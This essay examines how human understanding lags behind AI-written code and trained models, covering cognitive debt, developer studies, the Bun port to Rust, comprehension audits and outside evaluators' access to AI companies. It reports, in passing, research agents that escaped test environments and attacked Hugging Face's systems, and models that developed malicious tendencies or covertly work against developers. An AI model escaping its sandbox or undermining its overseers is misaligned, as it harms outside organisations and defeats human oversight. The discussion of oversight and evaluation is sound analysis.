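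The best-known example in *Programming as Theory Building* is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full program text, a good deal of documentation and advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, instead of using features that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help, and about ten years on, its original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

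Naur heard this anecdote from people involved, according to Invent with Python's (2025) summary of his essay. It shows that good documentation can fail to pass on a program's theory, but not how often that happens. Many programmers have successfully taken over code written by strangers.

Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results for years. People discover that it is dead only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory, and Naur thought it might often be better to write a new program.

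### Cognitive debt

Because agents can add code much faster than people can learn it, a team can now lose its understanding of a program even if nobody leaves. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, calls the result cognitive debt. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt* gives her definition as the accumulated loss of understanding of what a system does, why it does it, and who on the team knows what.

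Technical debt is in the code, while cognitive debt is in people's heads. If a programmer copies the same calculation into six places to save time, anyone who reads the program can find the copies, even after she retires. Suppose a team with tidy, well-tested code resigns on a Friday and a new team starts on Monday. The code and its technical debt haven't changed, but the cognitive debt has grown greatly because the new team doesn't yet understand the code. Cognitive debt also differs from Zittrain's intellectual debt, because the code may be easy to explain once somebody reads it.

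LeadDev reports that Storey described a team in which one member supervised the AI that generated the code and the others couldn't follow it. The supervisor didn't really understand the code either. When someone asked for a change, they were told that every attempt to change something broke something else. Because the program worked, nobody had noticed that it was already dead by Naur's account, in which a program dies when no one working on it understands it.

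Storey (2026) writes that cognitive debt seldom causes failed builds or subtle bugs after release. This makes it hard to measure, and most of the evidence so far comes from people's own accounts. In a later article, *Cognitive debt*, Storey reports that practitioners who responded to her posts said it was a significant problem for them. People without the problem had less reason to respond.

It isn't obvious how Naur's three marks apply to an agent. An agent opening an unfamiliar codebase is in much the same position as the second compiler group, since it has the program text and whatever documentation exists. The blog post *Holding A Theory* (codepoetics) argues that language models have no theory of the program they are working on and so tend to extend it in odd ways, but are inhumanly good at following the traces of a theory that programmers left in the code. That seems to describe how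 agents do on the first two marks. An agent can often work out from the code why a function exists, but it can't find out about the union agreement if nobody wrote it down. Agents have improved a lot on the third mark and now make many changes successfully.

Even an agent that had all three marks would lose most of what it worked out during a session unless something saved it. Its explanation of a design choice the following week might then be a plausible guess based on the finished code, so an engineer who relies on that explanation needs some way to check it.

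### How much code agents write

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Google reports 75%, and Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

The companies calculated these shares themselves and may count AI-written code in different ways. The shares also don't measure how much of the code anyone understands. An engineer who describes a function precisely, reads what the agent writes and corrects two lines may understand it as well as if she had typed it. Another may approve the same function because the tests pass, and in both cases it counts as written by AI.

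Remarks from people at the companies are more revealing, though there are few of them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask a second instance of Astra to read what the first produced. He thought people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

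Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was mostly talking about the tools, and thought he could be far more productive if he learned to combine the agents, prompts and other aids that had appeared over the previous year. People often repeat his remark as a confession that he can't understand AI-written code. A programmer can catch up with the tools and still know less about her own code than before, because the tools make it so easy to produce more.

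### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the translation took less time than anyone would need to read them. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Zig programmers must release the computer's memory themselves, and that mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust prevents many such mistakes automatically.

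Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at a time, and the port took 11 days from start to merge. Reading the original program alone, at an assumed 400 lines an hour, would take about 1,340 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work. If Sumner had read continuously for all 11 days, he would have finished about a fifth of it. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, nearly 200 times the assumed reading speed. The finished port added just over a million lines to the project.

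Sumner relied on several checks instead of reading everything. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and read over the resulting guides. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, two more instances of Claude looked for errors in the changes without seeing the first instance's reasoning. Sumner also relied on Bun's existing tests, which worked equally well on the old and new versions because programmers had written them in a third language. On one platform, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. He confirmed that the tests were really running and that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read what he calls a lot of the code side by side with the original.

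These checks caught many errors before the merge, but at least 19 got through. In one, a line of Zig both ran an internal check and updated a list that the program needed. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version users receive, so the list was no longer updated there. In another, an agent had set a temporary limit on how many long file names Bun could store, with a comment saying that a later phase should replace it. The limit lowered the maximum from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached it. Anyone who read the comment would probably have asked whether the later phase had happened.

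Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 errors and that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, but outsiders can check some of his account. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in a copy of Claude Code, so the port is running on many computers.

Sumner says that the new code feels very similar to the old and that anyone who understands the Zig will understand the Rust. There is good reason to believe him, because he told the agents to translate the program closely and keep its design, so the team's understanding of the old program should mostly apply to the new one. The errors came largely from places where the Rust looked like the Zig but behaved differently, and there the team's existing knowledge would mislead them.

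The port was therefore an unusually favourable case. It started with a working program that specified almost everything the new one should do, a huge set of tests, and people who had spent years learning why the program was built as it was. A company that asked agents for half a million lines of new software would start with none of these. The agents might be just as fast, but the engineers would have no understanding of an earlier program to carry over.

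### What studies of developers measure

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less about code when AI helps them write it. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (ready-made code that other programs can call on) that none of them had used. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do, and how to find errors in them.

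The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%). With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from one to seven points. The measured gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Those with AI weren't significantly faster. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* puts the average times, based on the paper's charts, at about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without.

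What people did with the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
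| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups in the first and last rows both let AI write the code, but those in the last row then asked about it and understood it much better. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may only reflect that curious people ask more questions and also do better on quizzes. If it holds up in a larger experiment, people can let AI write their code and still understand it.

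The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation*, questions some readers' conclusion that the study proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The study doesn't prove that. The participants spent about half an hour learning something new, with an older model in a chat window, and took the quiz straight afterwards. The study didn't test whether they could still use Trio a month later, or what happens to engineers who already know their code. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, although over half had been programming for at least seven years. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat window does, because people spend less time thinking about what to ask, but their experiment didn't test this.

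In the first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. A stricter warning in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25%. Companies that want staff to do some work without AI may have a similar problem.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of developers at work. It is based on records from a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Output here means pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

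| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so gains were more likely to appear there than at most companies.

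Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. If the earlier review rate of 89% applied in early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

Even so, the company adopted nearly the same share of proposed changes as before, and the share of changes that undid an earlier one stayed about level. He and his colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about obvious mistakes, since programmers undo a change when it visibly breaks something. But if a change works and nobody knows why it was made that way, it won't show up in these figures until someone has to modify it.

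Human review also spreads knowledge through a team, as He and colleagues note. A reviewer who reads a colleague's change learns how that part of the program works, even when she finds nothing wrong. If an AI reviews the change instead, she does not learn this, even if the AI catches every bug she would have caught. The study did not test what developers knew, so it shows that one source of understanding shrank but not how much understanding was lost.

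Something similar may be happening in public software projects. *On Autopilot* (2026) reports that projects closed many pull requests by people working with AI without explicit review, and that 67.5% of these joint contributions came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved contributions from such people faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. One would expect these contributors to get more scrutiny, since they are the least likely to have the program's theory.

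METR's randomised trial of early 2025 found almost the opposite effect on speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on public projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR suggested that one reason for the slowdown was that the developers knew their projects in detail, and much of that knowledge wasn't written down where the AI could find it. This fits Naur's account rather well. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found a related pattern. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the codebase and by a statistically insignificant 12% in parts from before 2022. The newer parts also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

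The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered these results unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the real gain was probably larger.

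Both METR trials measured time, and He and colleagues measured output. Only Shen and Tamkin tested understanding, and they tested knowledge of a library rather than of a program the participants were responsible for. None of these studies tested engineers for all three of Naur's marks. A study could do so by choosing recent changes at random and asking the people responsible to explain each one and modify it without AI. Engineers' own impressions of how well they understand their code would be a poor substitute for such a test, since the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by a wide margin.

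### The comparison with compilers

Hardly any programmer reads the machine instructions that her compiler produces, and few read the libraries they use. One might therefore say that AI only continues a long and successful habit of relying on code one hasn't read. But programmers have good reasons to rely on a compiler, and most of those reasons apply less well to an agent:

| Reason for trust | Compiler | Agent working from a request in English |
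|---|---|---|
| Specification | A published standard says what nearly every statement means | The request leaves many decisions open |
| Determinism | The same code and settings normally give the same result | The same request can give different programs |
| Tests | Everyone who uses the compiler also tests it | Often only one project uses the code, and the agent may write the tests too |
| Formal proof | Available for a few compilers | Possible if someone states the requirement mathematically, but rare |

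Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to delete inactive customers from the shop's records. The agent has to decide whether inactive means a year without an order or three, and whether to keep a customer who is still owed a refund. A compiler would reject such a request, but the agent will choose a rule. If it also writes the tests, they may treat deleting a customer who is owed a refund as correct. Running the request again might produce a program with a different rule.

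Compilers make mistakes as well. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a mathematical proof that much of its translation is correct, and its errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. Programmers who trust an ordinary compiler are therefore relying on its long record and many users, and those who need more assurance can use a compiler that comes with a proof.

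The larger difference is that when an agent writes code and nobody reads it, the unread code is what people will have to change. A programmer who ignores the compiler's output still reads her own code, and her theory of the program is about that code. If a customer wants a new feature, she changes what she wrote and runs the compiler again. Engineers using agents could try to treat their English requests as the real program and regenerate the code each time, but then every small change might alter behaviour that nobody had mentioned.

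Fifty years ago, Weizenbaum wrote that people who want to program in English have probably never tackled a truly difficult problem. The programmer Natalie, who quotes him on her blog, thinks AI-written code at best covers up a lack of good abstractions, which are ways to use something without knowing its details. A library that sorts a list is a good abstraction because a programmer can rely on a short description of what it does. A thousand new lines from an agent have no reliable description unless someone writes one and checks it. This distinction is useful, but Natalie's conclusion is too sweeping. AI translated half a million lines of Zig for Bun, which a better abstraction could not have done, and Bun's users got fewer crashes.

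The comparison with compilers works best for tasks like Bun's. The old program served as a detailed specification, the tests didn't depend on the agents, and the Rust compiler can rule out whole classes of memory errors without anyone reading the code, except in the roughly 4% marked as unsafe. The port wasn't deterministic, but that mattered less because the team needed only one good result. The comparison works worst for a new system that has vague requirements and is expected to keep changing for years, such as the software an AI company uses to run its experiments.

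### Checking what the engineers know

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the engineers inside AI companies as well as their code. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, study it, and then question the engineers responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The engineers would have to answer without AI. Each important aspect would need at least one engineer who understood it, but no one would need to understand everything. If they failed, they would have to stop development and any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

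The auditor would expect thorough knowledge of the design, how the code behaves and how the team produced it. But as with Barrett and colleagues' method, nobody would have to explain more about how a model works internally than the rest of the industry knows.

A company couldn't audit everything, but a sample would reveal a widespread problem. If people don't understand a share q of the work, and an audit always detects this, the chance that n random audits find at least one case is

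1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A company that audited 20 pieces of work would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that its staff didn't understand if such work made up a tenth of the total, but only an 18% chance if it made up a hundredth. Auditors could improve the odds of finding rare cases by concentrating on the most important code.

Nobody has yet shown that such audits work in an AI company. They would take time from the busiest people, and a company racing its competitors might prefer an auditor who asks easy questions. Engineers might also study hard only for the work they expect an auditor to choose. But engineers can't pass an audit by clicking a button, as they can with a rule that someone must approve each change. If they prepare by learning how their code works, the audit has achieved its purpose.

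Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, suggests that teams could use AI to maintain their shared understanding as well as to produce code faster. An agent could list the design decisions in a large change and question the engineer about them before she approves it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who did best had let the assistant write their code and then asked it questions. However, they only had to understand a couple of short tasks, which is much less than a change of a million lines.

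## Who holds the knowledge

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which every important aspect of a project needs an engineer who understands it, but nobody has to understand the whole. Most large technical projects already run this way. This is safe only if the engineers can understand the whole project as a group, even when none of them does individually.

### Relying on what other people know

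In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it. A patient who can't read her scan has good reasons to believe she has an ulcer if she has good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig thought that scientists depend on one another in the same way, and gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either each author knows the result second-hand, or the group knows it and no single person does.

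Understanding is harder to pass on than a result. A patient can learn that she has an ulcer and still not know what would happen if she stopped taking her tablets. But she can ask her doctor, who may ask a pharmacist. A group arguably understands a system if its members can work out, by asking one another, why the system did something and what it would do under other conditions.

Philip Kitcher, also a philosopher, showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a group may do better when its members don't all follow the most promising idea. Suppose ten engineers are looking for a fault that has a 70% chance of being in the data and a 30% chance of being in the software. Each engineer who searches the right place has a 50% chance of finding it, independently of the others. If all ten search the data, they have just under a 70% chance of success. If six search the data and four search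 the software, they have a 97% chance.

Each engineer would rightly judge the data the best place to look, so ten engineers acting on that judgement alone would all search there. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can spread them out. If everyone searching the right place is equally likely to get the credit, some engineers will prefer the less crowded search. In this example, seven would search the data and three would search elsewhere, giving them a nearly 96% chance of success.

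Whoever finds such a fault can tell the others where it is. A group has more trouble when the answer depends on combining what different people know.

### An airliner and a trained model

No one person can explain everything in an airliner. The people who design the wing need to know the engine's weight, thrust and vibration, but not how its turbine blades survive the heat. The engine maker documents these figures and tests that the engine stays within them. If a wing cracks, investigators can check which part exceeded its figures and question the people who designed that part.

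But the documents have to be accurate. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, and it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had listed a limit of 0.6 degrees of tail movement, while the final version of the software could move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time. Some people at Boeing knew the true figure, but not everyone who needed it did. Investigators could still identify MCAS's role in the crashes because engineers had designed it to do a particular job.

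Teams also build AI models, and much of their knowledge combines in the same way. One team knows where the training text came from, another knows why some chips failed in March, and a third knows what the optimisation procedure does. The engineers who run the chips need to know how much text there is and how fast to deliver it, but they don't have to read it.

But all of the teams' work ends up in the same weights. Training on text sets them, and training on programming tasks and training the model to refuse dangerous requests both change them. No particular weights belong to the safety team, and no document guarantees which of the model's behaviors will stay the same after the programming team's training. If the model starts flattering people, the fault may not be in any one engineer's part of the model.

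Suppose two workers had taken the tomato grower's photographs, one photographing the ripe tomatoes at noon and the other the unripe ones at dusk. Each could describe their own work completely without mentioning the rule the sorter learned. They could still discover it by comparing notes, since brightness is one of only two measurements. With a large model, even complete notes may not be enough to discover what it learned. Anthropic had records of the models it kept for answering harmful requests, but found out only later that some had developed malicious tendencies.

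People can pool some of what they know about a model's learned behaviour. If a thousand testers each find a different way past its safeguards, together they know more than any one of them. But their list covers only inputs that somebody has tried, and it helps with new inputs only if someone can work out what the successful ones have in common. Pooling therefore works well for knowledge of the data, hardware and training code, but less well for knowledge of the behaviour they produce.

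### Who sees what

Even where pooling knowledge would work, experts often can't see one another's evidence, most of which is held by companies. According to Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, and more than 90% in 2025. The companies with the most advanced models hold the weights, training records and unreleased models. Academics can download some less advanced models and study them in full, but they mostly use the leading ones through the same interface as customers.

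Companies also disclose less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. They were least open about their training data and computation. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

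Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated the 100 indicators and made several of them harder to meet. It also scored four of the 13 companies for the first time, so the two averages cover different groups. A company with a perfect score would have disclosed a great deal about how it made and sold its model, but not necessarily why the model behaves as it does.

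Lack of access to unreleased models probably contributes more to the gap than missing documents do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's evaluators saw results from three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. METR's finding that development had roughly doubled in speed depends partly on these models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that someone who plotted only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) An academic could therefore have analysed every public score correctly and still got the trend wrong.

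The same gap affects what outsiders learn about accidents. *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in Science in August 2026 by the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz, argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz was writing after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Outside the companies, he writes, "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But Hugging Face could see only the attack, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been told to do and how they got out.

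Even people who work for a developer don't have access to everything. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only people admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Such rules reduce the risk of leaks, but they also make it less likely that someone on another team will recognise a problem they have seen before.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

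Some of what experts know isn't written down, so publishing every document would not pass all of it on. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None of the scientists he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact didn't always help.

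Collins's study is a standard example of tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put all of it into words. In one case, the laser worked only if a certain electrical lead was short, which the scientists didn't know at first. Someone who closely copied a working laser would get the length right by accident, but someone working from a circuit diagram could easily make the lead too long, because a diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are.

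Training a large model probably involves a lot of tacit knowledge. An engineer may have learned from dozens of runs which sudden rises in the loss will pass and which mean she should stop the run, without being able to state a rule for it. When she changes employer, her old company loses that judgement, even though it keeps all its records. Her new employer gains it, even if she brings no files and honours her confidentiality agreements.

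Commercial secrecy may keep less from rivals than from the public, because AI companies hire one another's researchers. California, where many of these companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. An academic who never hires anyone from these companies must rely on what the companies publish.

An outside evaluator therefore needs to talk to the staff. Test results won't include, for example, an engineer's suspicion that one of the tests has stopped working. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

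### How much outsiders should see

The best argument for wider access is that outsiders have already corrected the companies' own assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and framing, and METR's earlier finding that people answer such surveys unreliably.

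METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then examined the August edition with access to private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers with only the public version would have struggled to make either judgement.

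There are also good reasons to restrict access. Each person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or deceive. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to help with dangerous requests, and the company can't undo the release. These are strong objections to giving everyone full access, but weaker objections to letting a few vetted people work in the company's offices on its computers.

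Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because the facts that explain a risk may be the ones a rival would most like to know. After METR published its report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the report's many redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. But he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

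McCandlish may be right about the roadmap, but readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a training method or something embarrassing. Like Hardwig's patient, they don't have the evidence, so they need good reasons to think that METR has good reasons for its conclusions. It helps that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It would help more if a second group, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could see the same material and say whether it agreed.

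Outside evaluators can run some tests on an AI model without either they or the developer revealing confidential material. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the questions in advance. Both first approved the test code. The weights and the encrypted questions then went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's hardware that can prove which program it is running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. The same method should work for other tests with a fixed set of questions, but it wouldn't help an investigator search a year of training records for something nobody has thought to ask about.

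### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for such assessors, including that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

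Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require certain narrow kinds of redaction. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

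These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's November report on the pace of development also came from an earlier, separate agreement, so it doesn't test the new terms.

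OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks and limits vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it |
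| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access, starting in December, are not comparable to an employee's. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Von Arx, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI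 follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's six-person team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its four months of work at OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a fault that appears only in an unreleased model, the public won't learn of it, although the committee will.

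The law doesn't require either company to do any of this, and each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). A bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may publish. Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

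Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. It told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so the evaluators lost someone who knew both the company's systems and what they had been looking for.

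That investigation shows how little a few people can check, even inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. With more time on site, the team could have checked more of that output, but they would still have needed agents to decide which records were worth reading.

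## Whether understanding must fall further behind

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the agents' records but read them after the attack was over. In 1960, people were already arguing about this kind of delay.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand the behaviour of every machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. Machines do some things far faster than people, so a machine may have finished a task before anyone works out what it is doing. He concluded that people can prevent disasters only if their understanding of machines develops in step with the machines' performance.

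Being able to stop a machine isn't enough if its operator doesn't know when to stop it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who can't stand up because he can't feel his body's position. He also described the owner of an automatic bottle factory who sets it to produce as much as possible. Unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

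Wiener's main evidence was a program at IBM that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought designers of such programs lost an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine took to reach its conclusions.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed. He replied in Science that September, in a piece partly reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have belong to the programmer or follow from the programmer's rules. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

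Samuel and Wiener could both have been right about the tomato sorter, because they were addressing different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's behaviour comes from, and the sorter's rule about brightness came entirely from the grower's photographs and the training procedure. Wiener was asking whether people find out about a machine's behaviour in time, and the grower didn't know what had gone into the sorter.

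Looking back at an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed a great deal to human progress. That was a reasonable judgment of two decades of computing, but most computers in 1981 followed rules written by people, so their record is weak evidence about trained models. Samuel also noted that Wiener had misjudged in 1952 what computers would be good at. Wiener had expected automatic factories and doubted that machines could take over the handling of information, but the reverse was closer to the truth.

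### Three trends in current AI

In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote that neural networks were gaining abilities faster than people were learning the principles behind them. In June 2026, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science* about three trends that could widen this gap. TechRadar summarises the editorial in *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

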